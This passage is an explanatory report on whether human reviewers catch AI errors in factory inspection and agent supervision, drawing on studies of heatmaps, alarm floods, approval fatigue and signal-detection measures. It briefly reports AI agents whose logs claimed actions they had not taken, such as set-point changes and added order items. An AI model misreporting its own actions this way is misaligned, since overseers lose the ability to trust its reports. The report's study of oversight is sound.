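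Suppose a well-run line makes 10,000 boards, 10 of them defective, and the camera flags all 10 along with 200 good boards. An operator who releases every flagged board without looking is right 95% of the time. The station looks efficient, but all 10 defective boards ship. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) notes that excessive false rejects slow production and reduce operators' confidence.

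Here reviewers overrule the camera without checking, whereas the developers of the sensor system expected inspectors to agree with it. In both cases the reviewer gives the answer that has usually been right, so a plant cannot tell whether reviewers are checking just from how often they agree with the AI.

The usual remedy is to put a second model between the camera and the operator to remove likely false calls. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection* cites one such filter that raised a detector's F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses in one number, from 46% to 78% on one dataset. But a filter can also remove a real defect before anyone sees it, which engineers call a slip.

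Suppose the filter removes 150 of the 200 false calls and 1 of the 10 defects. The operator now gets 59 boards, 9 of them defective, and review time falls from 35 minutes to about 10. Suppose also that the operator used to release 3 defects by habit. If the operator now releases only 1, total escapes fall from 3 to 2, including the defect the filter removed. If the operator still releases 3, total escapes rise to 4. The filter saves about 25 minutes in both cases, so a manager who looks only at time would call it a success even if more defects escaped.

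### Alarm floods at Milford Haven

In an alarm flood, an operator gets more alarms than anyone could read and act on. A serious fault in a process plant disturbs other equipment, and each disturbance can set off its own alarm. These alarms may all be true, so filtering out false alarms doesn't solve the problem.

The explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 involved no AI, but the operators had the job that plants now give to people who supervise AI. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists several failings. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The screens did not give the operators the overview of the process they needed, and too many alarms made their response less effective. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

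The wrong valve reading and the flood of alarms made each other worse. An operator can check a doubtful reading against others, but each new alarm leaves less time for it. An operator who needs 20 seconds to understand each alarm can get through 30 in ten minutes. If 120 arrive in that time, the operator can clear the screen only by acknowledging most of them unread.

HSE also lists poor maintenance and a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed. Fewer alarms would have given the operators a better chance of noticing the faulty valve, though they would not have repaired it.

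The remedies are to remove alarms that need no action, rank the others and show the state of the whole process on one screen. A company with 300 inspection cameras faces a similar risk when a faulty update makes all of them raise an alert within minutes. Software can combine these alerts into one, but the combined alert can hide a different fault on one camera. The screen should therefore still list any device whose readings differ from the rest.

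### Production pressure

People often have reasons to let things continue, as the attempt to keep the refinery running shows. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without much thought. Participants checked less when the task seemed unimportant or they were in a hurry. One said of working in a rush: "I just need to get it done, even if it is lower quality."

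Success had a similar effect. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," said another. These are a few people's memories of their own behaviour, and none of them worked on a production line. But their explanation makes sense, because skipping a check is often rational for the person who skips it. A reviewer gains from checking when:

*chance that the AI is wrong × chance of spotting the error × value of a catch to the reviewer > effort of the check*

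Suppose the AI is wrong on 1 board in 200, the reviewer spots 90% of its errors, and each check takes 10 seconds. The reviewer then catches one error for about every 37 minutes of checking. If the AI improves to 1 error in 2,000, each catch takes more than six hours. A reviewer whose manager counts boards per hour, and who never hears what happened to the boards, has almost nothing to gain by checking.

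The plant values a catch differently than the reviewer does. At $0.10 a check, a catch costs about $22 with the weaker AI and $222 with the better one. If an escape costs $200, the plant should stop asking reviewers to check the better AI. If an escape costs $1,000, those checks are still worth paying for, but the reviewer has the same reason to skip them. The plant then has to change what the reviewer gains, for example by counting the errors people catch as well as the boards they clear.

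Checking everything is also unpleasant. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes to review 82 graded answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses or making sure that borderline cases were graded fairly. Faas and colleagues conclude that reviewers need a clear role and a meaningful contribution as well as good information.

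Protected review time is enough working time that managers reserve for checks. The time needed is easy to calculate but hard to predict from an AI system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases. A plant should therefore measure the review load in a trial before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

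If reviewers don't have the hours, the plant can send them fewer cases, as described in the previous section. If it tells them to hurry through the same number instead, they sign off on just as many but check fewer.

### Why a better AI can have harder errors

Most of these causes get stronger as the AI improves. Errors become rarer, so reviewers expect them less and learn that checking seldom finds any. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, if engineers have already fixed the obvious ones.

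The total number of errors that get through is:

*remaining errors = AI errors × (1 − share the reviewer catches)*

Suppose a camera makes 50 wrong verdicts per 10,000 boards and the reviewer catches 80% of them, which leaves 10. A better camera makes only 20, but the reviewer now expects fewer mistakes and catches only 40% of them. That leaves 12, so slightly more errors get through even though the AI is much better. If the reviewer still caught 60%, 8 errors would remain, fewer than with the old camera.

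According to a NASA presentation on automation research, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. The degree of automation is how much of the task the machine does, not how often it is right, though the two often rise together. In the flight simulation, the benefit was larger than the loss.

A visible failure can make people attentive again. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed had caught an AI citing an article that did not exist, and said this "snapped me out of it". It is unclear how long this effect lasts. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that people's trust grows with every ordinary success and that severe failures may be too rare to correct it, so the first clear sign of the problem may be a serious accident. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure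 the effect.

### When the output is a chain of actions

A circuit board reviewer makes one judgement about one picture. A person who supervises an AI agent may get a record of 60 steps, such as opening files, changing values and running tests. If one step is wrong, more than 98% of the steps are still right. The wrong step can also make every later step look reasonable.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied this with a web-browsing agent in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). Twelve employees of a large technology company supervised three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, participants and the agent together failed 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three added items and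 the participant believed it, although the browser showed two. The air-drying plant had the same problem when its agents reported set-point changes they had not made.

Participants complained that the records were long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They tested it with another 12 people, who found errors faster, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but whose accuracy hardly changed. When these participants missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. A plant that measured only review time or reviewers' satisfaction would have concluded that the display worked.

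People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process, but a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out correctly. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes interviews with 17 software developers who relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of reviewing everything. The same paper cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use computers, in which the choice of method changed how many problematic actions people were exposed to more than it changed their ability to correct them.

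In their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, defective but able to pass the automatic checks, or defective in a way that made the checks fail. People readily recognised faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed defects that passed the checks and remained confident. Many had done some checking, but it was too general to reveal the fault, and some saw evidence of the defect and misread it.

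This is not rubber-stamping in the strict sense, since the reviewers were active. Someone reviewing an agent's code for a conveyor might run it, see the belt start and stop, and approve it, but a fault may appear only when two sensors trigger at once. The remedy is to decide what would show that the code is wrong and test for that, for instance with a program that triggers both sensors in a simulation. Writing these tests takes skilled work for every new machine, but a failed test gives the reviewer the kind of signal that people in the experiment noticed.

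Reviewers who receive many requests can also develop what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue", in which they stop paying attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of its requests for permission in Anthropic's study of millions of interactions. This figure does not show how many requests they examined, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless.

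New Claude Code users let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, adds that the default settings require approval for every action, so part of the change may reflect users configuring the product to their preferences. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They seem to move from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop). That can be a sensible use of attention when they can still undo changes to code, but it is less sensible when the agent controls a machine that may move before they intervene.

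Careless approvals can also affect later versions of the AI. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which developers train systems on people's responses, including those of overseers who have stopped paying attention.

### Loss of skill

A person who wants to check the AI may no longer be able to. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her work on the "ironies of automation". When an automated system takes over the routine work, the operator's job is to watch it and step in when it fails. The operator loses practice and no longer knows the state of the process in detail. Better automation therefore leaves the operator less prepared to step in, and the situations that require intervention are likely to be difficult.

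Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents. They add that people who learn a job with an agent may never acquire the skills to check its work, and that experts also rely too much on AI, particularly just outside their own field. One programmer interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said "my coding skills are getting rusty" because the AI generated everything. Much of the evidence about agents comes from personal accounts like this one, which don't show how quickly a factory inspector or an oven operator would lose the ability to find a fault.

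Reviewers may lose more skill under some arrangements than others. An inspector who rechecks 291 boards a shift still looks at defects all day, but only the types the camera can find. If the camera began to miss other types, the plant would most need the inspector's ability to recognise them. A process operator who has spent two years only watching an AI system adjust an oven may have lost more skill than the inspector.

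Unaided practice addresses this. The 15 minutes of blind inspection suggested earlier would help with skill as well as complacency, provided the boards include types of defect the camera tends to miss. An oven operator needs longer because the effect of a change may take hours to appear. A plant could run one shift a month by hand on a product that is cheap to scrap, and accept higher energy use and waste that day. Practice on a simulator costs less, but it will not teach the operator to recognise a worn roller if the simulator does not include one.

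New staff need to practice judging boards by eye before they start to work with the AI. If they do this for several weeks and check their judgments against an electrical test, they can then compare the camera's results with their own judgment. Work is slower during those weeks, and the plant has to repeat the training for every new employee.

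## Do people catch the AI's mistakes in inspection tasks?

People catch many of the AI's mistakes, but they also overrule correct verdicts, and can add more errors than they fix. At a Siemens factory, workers who saw only the AI's score for each circuit board made more than twice as many errors as the AI alone. Workers who also saw where the AI had flagged a possible defect made fewer errors than the AI. However, in a simulated chocolate factory, a marker in the wrong place nearly doubled the share of faults that people missed.

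### Circuit boards at Siemens

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of 56 workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021. Each worker judged 200 photographs of circuit boards, of which 28 (14%) showed a defect such as a missing or wrong component. The workers knew the products, had a picture of a faultless board for comparison, and had 35 minutes for the whole set.

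An AI system scored every board from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong, but not how often. They randomly assigned some workers to see only the score and the others to see a heatmap as well. The heatmap, a simple form of explanation, coloured the parts of the picture where the AI suspected a defect. The same AI produced the scores and the heatmaps, so it was equally accurate in both groups.

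The main measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of good boards the worker approved and the percentage of defective boards the worker rejected. The last two columns of the table show the results as boards per worker.

| | Balanced accuracy | Defects detected | Defective boards approved | Good boards rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95.6% | 92.9% | 2 | 3 |
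| Workers with the score only | 88.6% | 82.0% | About 5 | About 8 |
| Workers with score and heatmap | 96.3% | 93.0% | About 2 | About 1 |

The AI was wrong about 5 of the 200 boards. Workers who saw only its score overruled 86.4% of its wrong verdicts, so each worker corrected about 4 of the 5. But they also overruled 6.5% of its 195 correct verdicts, which added about 13 errors per worker. In 4 or 5 of those 13 cases, the worker approved a defective board that the AI had caught.

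Workers with the heatmap overruled 96.9% of the wrong verdicts and only 1.4% of the correct ones. Of these 26 workers, 19 did better than the AI alone. They took about 5 seconds per board, the same as the other group, and their results varied less from person to person. The heatmap likely helped because it showed workers where to look. From a low score, a worker learns only that something may be wrong somewhere on a crowded board, and one who looks and finds nothing may decide that the AI is mistaken.

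Review by a worker with a heatmap saves little money compared with using the AI alone. At the prices used earlier ($200 for releasing a defective board and $20 for scrapping a good one), errors on the 200 boards cost $460 with the AI alone, about $1,170 with a worker who sees only the score, and about $405 with a worker who has the heatmap. After about $10 for the worker's time, review with a heatmap saves roughly $45. One more released defect for every four or five workers would cancel that saving.

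### How far the Siemens result carries

The figures for catching the AI's mistakes come from only five pictures, which every worker saw. The difference between 86.4% and 96.9% is about half a mistake per worker. Other mistakes, such as voids hidden under a chip, could have produced very different figures.

Senoner and colleagues left 8 of the 56 workers out of the main analysis. Six ran out of time, one did far worse than the rest of the group, and one approved all 200 boards. That last worker would have judged 86% of the boards correctly while releasing all 28 defective ones. Researchers often exclude such people to measure how well people do when they try, but a plant can't exclude them because it needs to detect rubber-stamping.

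The heatmap still helps when all 56 workers are included. The difference in balanced accuracy is then 8.1 percentage points, compared with 7.7 in the main analysis, which excluded some of them. The result for defect detection is slightly less robust. It was no longer statistically significant in one alternative analysis, which kept the poor performer but excluded the slow workers and the worker who approved everything.

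Defects were also far more common in the experiment than on most lines. Senoner and colleagues argue that this probably had little effect on the comparison between the two groups, because both saw the same boards. That is reasonable, but detection rates could be lower where defects are rare. Workers there would also find that more of the AI's flags were false alarms. In the experiment, 26 of the 29 boards that the AI flagged were defective, compared with about a third of flagged boards on the example line from earlier sections.

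The Siemens experiment had no group that worked without AI, because a whole shift had only 56 workers and the researchers wanted enough people in each group. They did include an unaided group when they repeated the task online with people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small jobs. Senoner and colleagues report these averages for the 430 people they kept:

| Online participants | Balanced accuracy | Defects detected |
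|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 72.4% | 53.6% |
| With the score only | 81.4% | 66.4% |
| With score and heatmap | 87.6% | 77.7% |

The AI helped these people, and the heatmap helped them more, but even the best group did much worse than the AI alone. A plant that gave this job to untrained temporary staff would have released about three times as many defects as one that followed the AI. Another 69 people, about one in seven of those who finished on time, approved every board, compared with one worker in 50 at Siemens.

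The same researchers tested 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The heatmap raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but they did not find any more lesions. They accepted more of the AI's correct verdicts (82.1% instead of 72.4%) and overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% instead of 57.7%). An explanation can therefore raise overall accuracy while people catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. A plant that tests heatmaps should count how often inspectors overrule correct verdicts separately from how often they overrule wrong ones.

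### Chocolate bars and misplaced highlights

A heatmap can also highlight the wrong place. It usually comes from a different program than the one that classifies the picture, so the AI may correctly identify an item as defective while the heatmap marks a part with no defect. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, studied what people do when this happens.

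Two experiments each had 30 participants, mostly students. The participants looked at pictures of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether one of the bars had a small fault. Before each picture, they read a message stating whether the AI had classified the mould as faulty. In half of each experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The researchers wrote the verdicts and placed the boxes themselves instead of using a real AI, so they knew which ones were wrong.

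In the second experiment, every fault was a fracture, which had been the hardest type to see in the first. Each participant judged 150 moulds with boxes and 150 without:

| What the simulated AI did | Moulds out of 150 | Human errors, verdict only | Human errors, verdict and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the fault, box in the right place | 70 | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Found the fault, box in the wrong place | 15 | 29.3% | 54.1% |
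| Missed the fault, no box | 15 | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Flagged a good mould, box on a good bar | 15 | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Passed a good mould, no box | 35 | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. Overall, the boxes cut errors from 24.3% to 12.5% and decision time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. Someone who always repeated the AI's verdict would have been wrong 20% of the time. As at Siemens, people did worse than the AI when they had only its verdict, and better when they also saw a location.

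The first experiment used six types of fault, including air bubbles, hairs and scratches, and most were easier to see. A correct box reduced errors from 19.3% to 5.0%, and a misplaced one raised them from 17.2% to 27.4%. Participants were no more accurate with the AI's verdict alone than without any AI, but they were more accurate with the boxes.

Müller and colleagues recorded where people looked. In the second experiment, when the box was in the wrong place, participants searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the real fault in 54% of cases when the box was misplaced, compared with 75% when there was no box. Most people searched a little, and search times varied gradually from person to person.

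People seem to have used the box to test the AI. They saw that the marked bar was fine, concluded that the AI was wrong and approved the mould. Blind trust does not explain this mistake, because a participant who trusted the AI completely would have correctly called the mould faulty.

Müller and colleagues suggest two explanations. Participants may not have known that a correct verdict can come with a wrong box, in which case training could help. Or they may have decided that searching 80 other bars was not worth the effort. Training would do little about that, so the plant would need to improve the highlights or stop showing the unreliable ones.

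Two thirds of the moulds were faulty, far more than in most factories, but Müller and colleagues note that this rate can be normal where people see only items the AI has preselected. They replaced four participants in the second experiment, including one who fell asleep and two who could hardly see the faults.

### How often can a highlight mislead and still help?

The Siemens and chocolate results are consistent with each other. The Siemens figures are averages over all the boards, which can improve even if the heatmap misleads people on some boards. The chocolate experiments separate cases where the heatmap misleads people from cases where it doesn't, so they can be used to estimate how many misplaced highlights would cancel the benefit.

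Take only the moulds that the AI correctly calls faulty, and let *m* be the share of them with a misplaced box. In the second experiment, a correct box reduced errors by 30.8 percentage points and a misplaced one increased them by 24.8. The boxes help on average as long as:

*30.8 × (1 − m) > 24.8 × m*

The two sides are equal when *m* is about 55%. The first experiment gives a similar figure, 58%. In both experiments the actual share was 18%, well below the limit. The table shows how many faults people would miss at other shares, using the error rates from the second experiment:

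| Share of boxes in the wrong place | Faults missed with boxes | Faults missed without boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.9% | 32.7% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 32.5% |
| 30% | 17.6% | 31.7% |
| 55% | 30.6% | 30.8% |
| 80% | 43.7% | 30.0% |

This calculation assumes that people react to a misplaced box the same way however common such boxes are. They would probably rely on the boxes more if the boxes were nearly always right. If 5% were misplaced and people missed 90% of those faults instead of 54%, they would still miss only 6.3% of faults overall, so accurate boxes would remain worthwhile.

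If 5% of boxes are misplaced and the original error rates hold, though, about 60% of the faults that people still miss are ones with a misplaced box. If the AI misplaces boxes mainly for one type of defect, such as hairline cracks, the plant could release more cracked parts than before even though it releases fewer defective parts overall. A plant should therefore check the position of highlights separately for each type of defect before showing them to inspectors.

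The risk may be greater at a station that receives only flagged items. On the example line, the camera flags 93 defective boards and 198 good ones per shift. If 5% of the highlights on defective boards are misplaced, about 5 defective boards have a marked spot that looks fine, as do all 198 good ones. An inspector who releases every board whose marked spot looks fine is correct in about 98% of those releases. In the chocolate experiments, the same rule would have been correct only half the time, and people still often followed it.

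The plant could ask inspectors to search the whole board whenever the marked spot looks fine. This would add 10 seconds for each of 203 boards, or about 34 minutes and $20 per shift. Preventing a single $200 escape would cover that cost.

Müller and colleagues review older research on visual cues that found similar problems. In one mammography study, marks on healthy tissue led readers to conclude that patients with cancer were cancer-free. In other X-ray images, people found more tumours inside a suspicious area when it was marked with a complete circle instead of a dashed one, but they missed more tumours outside it. A more noticeable highlight may therefore increase both the benefit and the harm.

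*Beyond the Black Box*, a mathematical model of how people use AI advice, predicts that detailed explanations make people less likely to accept wrong advice but more likely to reject correct advice. It also predicts that they can increase mental effort when someone has little time, a complex task and doubts about the AI. The misplaced boxes are consistent with the model, since they led people to reject correct verdicts. The Siemens result is not, because workers with the heatmap rejected fewer correct verdicts and were no slower. A heatmap may be easier to use than the detailed explanations in the model, since a worker can check it at a glance.

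### Faulty advice in production planning

Researchers have also deliberately given people wrong advice in factory tasks other than inspection. In *Defective Still Deflective* (2016), Brauner, Calero Valdez and colleagues asked 20 people to compare stock levels with expected demand in a table and decide whether to order more. A traffic light beside the table sometimes gave a recommendation. In one part of the experiment the light was always right, and in another it was wrong half the time, no better than chance.

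| | No advice | Correct advice | Advice wrong half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, all tables | 92.6% | 95.1% | 86.5% |
| Correct decisions, tables with 12 lines | 90.0% | 93.2% | 79.0% |
| Time per table | 4.7 s | 3.0 s | 4.1 s |

Participants' accuracy fell by 6 percentage points when they had the unreliable light, and by 11 points on the longest tables. They learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they had many chances to notice that the light was unreliable, and they could have matched their unaided accuracy by ignoring it. If their accuracy was unchanged when the light was right, they must have been correct on only about 78% of the tables where it was wrong.

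The effect was smaller on short tables, which are easy to check. A company that tests a planning tool on a few simple orders may therefore wrongly conclude that its planners will also notice bad advice on a long list of parts.

*How Correct and Defect Decision Support Systems Influence Trust, Compliance, and Performance* (Brauner, Calero Valdez and colleagues, 2017) reports a second experiment, a game in which players ran a company for 16 turns. They ordered supplies and decided how much to spend on inspecting deliveries and on the quality of their own production. Each person played once with good order recommendations and once with recommendations that were good for five turns and then about 50% too low. Forty people completed both rounds.

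With good advice, players made an average profit of about 4,500 in the game's currency. With faulty advice, they lost about 17,300. Their trust in the system fell from 70% to 53% on the researchers' scale, so they had noticed something was wrong. But they changed the recommended orders only slightly more often, 10.4 times per round instead of 9.0. With the faulty system, players' trust was also unrelated to how closely they said they had followed its advice. A plant therefore can't assume that planners who say they distrust a tool will correct its recommendations.

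A later article, *What happens when decision support systems fail?* (Brauner, Philipsen and colleagues, 2019), reports that a faulty system reduced performance in a business game by 32%. People who found the system easier to use did better, and the researchers conclude that good usability can partly make up for wrong advice. However, doing well in the game may also have led players to rate the software more highly.

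These systems followed simple rules rather than using machine learning, and many participants in the table experiment were students or graduates, not planners. Real planners might notice sooner that an order is far below demand. But they would have more going on at once than the players did, and an AI system's errors are usually less obvious than recommendations that are 50% too low.

### Do people and AI do better together?

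*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews.

The results are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A value of about 0.2 is a small difference, and about 0.5 is a medium one.

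| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks where people choose between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, where the AI alone beats the person | −0.54 |
| The same, where the person alone beats the AI | +0.46 |

AI usually helped people, but the two together usually did worse than the better one alone. Inspection belongs with the tasks in the third row because the inspector chooses between "good" and "defective". In the online version of the Siemens task, people also did better with AI, but the AI would have done better still without them.

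Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that it matters whether the person or the AI is better alone, because someone who is good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust the AI. In an experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the same researchers had people look for fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%.

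If this explanation is right, review becomes harder to justify as AI improves, unless reviewers have information that the AI lacks. Inspectors can get such information by turning a board over or touching a loose connector, but not from the AI's own photograph alone. The results differed widely between experiments, so a plant can't use the averages to predict results on its own line.

On average, explanations made no significant difference in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues compared. Those experiments covered many kinds of explanation and task, which may be why the result differs from the clear benefit at Siemens. A heatmap that marks a missing component is easy to check, but a list of the words that led an AI to flag a hotel review as fake may not help anyone decide whether the review is real.

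*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) offers a different reason for the poor results. It re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical study gave people a single session with about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. An inspector who spends 10 seconds on each board gets through 30 in five minutes, and few people would learn an AI's weaknesses in that time.

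Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answers. When people received both explanations and correct answers, the person and AI together tended to do better than either alone (*g* = +0.30), although the true effect could be zero. When they received explanations without correct answers, the combination tended to do worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). Explanations may therefore help mainly when people can find out how far to trust them.

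Berger and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is between different experiments. None of the papers tested the same task with and without feedback, so something else about the studies could explain the difference. Feedback alone may not be enough. In Brauner's table experiment, participants got feedback after every decision and still followed bad advice, though they got no explanation to help them see which recommendations were wrong.

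A factory can give inspectors this kind of feedback if a later test shows whether each board is defective. For example, at the end of a shift, the station could show inspectors which of the boards they released failed the electrical test, with the AI's heatmap beside the real fault. They might learn that the heatmap is reliable for missing components but not for cracks.

### What a short session cannot show about shift work

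The Siemens task took about 17 minutes at 5 seconds a board, and each chocolate session lasted about an hour. An inspector works for eight hours and comes back the next day, so these experiments cannot show how tiredness, habit or months of practice affect the number of mistakes people catch.

Some of these effects could make real inspectors better than the participants. Inspectors can learn which defects the AI tends to miss and which harmless marks it keeps flagging. Berger and colleagues followed people from case to case in three studies with detailed enough data. People learned to agree with an AI that was better than they were only when they had useful information to learn from.

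Other effects could make inspectors do worse in a working factory than in the Siemens session. Mackworth's observers began to miss more signals after half an hour, and the Siemens session was shorter than that. Nobody was waiting for the boards, and no manager was counting how many each worker cleared per hour. The participants also knew that researchers were recording their decisions, which may have made them more careful.

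The largest difference may be how often workers come across a defect the AI missed. At Siemens, the AI missed 2 of the 28 defective boards, and a worker came across both in about 17 minutes. On the example line, the camera misses 7 defects among the 9,709 boards it passes. An inspector who checked those boards at 10 seconds each would get through about 2,500 in a shift of seven working hours and come across about two misses. The Siemens workers' success in catching the AI's mistakes is therefore weak evidence that this inspector would still be looking carefully after six hours.

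It is also unclear whether people would keep searching outside the highlighted area. Müller and colleagues suggest that some might give up after repeatedly finding nothing, but they also cite research in which people were reluctant to stop checking an automated system even when faults were extremely rare. A plant could test this on its own line by showing heatmaps in some weeks and hiding them in others over several months, and using an electrical test to count the defects that inspectors release with and without heatmaps.

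## How can a plant measure whether its reviewers catch errors?

A plant can test its reviewers by giving them some cases whose answers it already knows, then counting how many AI errors they catch and how many correct results they overrule. The review software's automatic records can expose reviews that cannot have been real, but they can't replace this test. The plant also has to compare the outcome with what the AI would have done alone, because a reviewer can catch most of the errors and still do more harm than good.

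### What the logs can and cannot show

Most review software records how often people overrule the AI (the override rate), how long each review takes and how many cases are waiting. These figures are easy to collect, so managers often use them to judge whether review is working.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 maintenance recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. One reviewer overrides those 20, and no errors remain. Another overrides 20 recommendations at random and catches 0.4 wrong ones on average. The second reviewer leaves 19.6 wrong recommendations in place and rejects 19.6 correct ones, so the plant ends up with about 39 mistakes instead of the 20 it would have had without review. Both reviewers have an override rate of 2%, the same as the AI's error rate.

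Review time is just as ambiguous, since a reviewer who takes a long time may be studying the case carefully or may have been interrupted by a phone call. A short queue may mean that the reviewer works efficiently or approves everything.

Logs are more useful for finding reviews that cannot have worked. If a picture takes two seconds to load and the reviewer approves after one second, the reviewer cannot have looked at the picture. The average review time can hide such cases, so the plant should count approvals made faster than anyone could read the evidence. It should also look for bursts, such as 40 approvals in the last two minutes of a shift.

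The override rate becomes informative once the plant knows the AI's error rate from another source. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes comparing the two rates as one way to measure human oversight of AI that writes and tests software, because an operator who never overrides a system known to make errors is not reviewing it. The number of overrides is also an upper limit on the number of errors the reviewer caught. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the reviewer changed only 5, the reviewer caught at most a quarter of the errors. The comparison needs enough cases, because with 50 recommendations and a 2% error rate, there is a 36% chance that none was wrong.

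Ghanem also recommends logging how many decisions include a judgement that the reviewer recorded before seeing the AI's verdict. The plant can compare these judgements with the final decisions to see how often reviewers change their minds. If a later test reveals the correct answer, the plant can count how many changes were from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

### Separating ability from readiness to reject

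A reviewer who catches 95% of defects may have sharp eyes or may simply reject nearly everything. Signal detection theory separates these explanations with two numbers, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies to people who check AI-assisted work:

*sensitivity d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

*criterion c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]*

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity measures how well the reviewer tells defective items from good ones, and it is 0 for someone who rejects both at the same rate. The criterion measures how readily the reviewer rejects items, with positive values for a reluctant reviewer and negative values for one who rejects readily.

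Three reviewers with the same sensitivity of 2 can get different results. One catches 84% of defects and rejects 16% of good items. Another, who is more reluctant to reject items, catches 50% of defects and rejects 2% of good items. A third, who is more suspicious, catches 98% of defects and rejects 50% of good items.

The group averages from the Siemens circuit-board experiment give a rough idea of how the heatmap helped. Senoner and colleagues reported balanced accuracy and the share of defects detected, which together determine the false-alarm rate. Workers who saw only the AI's score approved 2 × 88.6% − 82.0% = 95.2% of good boards, so they rejected 4.8% of them.

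| | Defects detected | Good boards rejected | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with the score only | 82.0% | 4.8% | 2.6 | 0.37 |
| Workers with score and heatmap | 93.0% | 0.4% | 4.1 | 0.59 |
| AI alone | 92.9% | 1.7% | 3.6 | 0.33 |

Workers with the heatmap were much better at telling good boards from defective ones and slightly more reluctant to reject boards. These values are approximate because the sensitivity of an average worker is not the same as the average of the workers' sensitivities. A false-alarm rate of 0.4% also amounts to less than one board per worker, so rounding alone could move the sensitivity of 4.1 anywhere from 4.0 to 4.3.

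The table shows how well people found defects with the AI's help. To measure how well they caught the AI's mistakes, a plant can count overruling a wrong verdict as a hit and overruling a correct one as a false alarm. Measured this way, the Siemens workers' sensitivity was 2.6 with the score and 4.1 with the heatmap, almost the same as their sensitivity to defects. For the radiologists in the companion experiment, sensitivity was 0.8 without the heatmap and 0.9 with it, while the criterion rose from 0.20 to 0.45. The heatmap therefore made the radiologists less willing to overrule the AI but hardly improved their ability to tell when it was wrong.

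*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. Managers can shift a reviewer's criterion with instructions or incentives, but a reviewer with low sensitivity needs better evidence or training.

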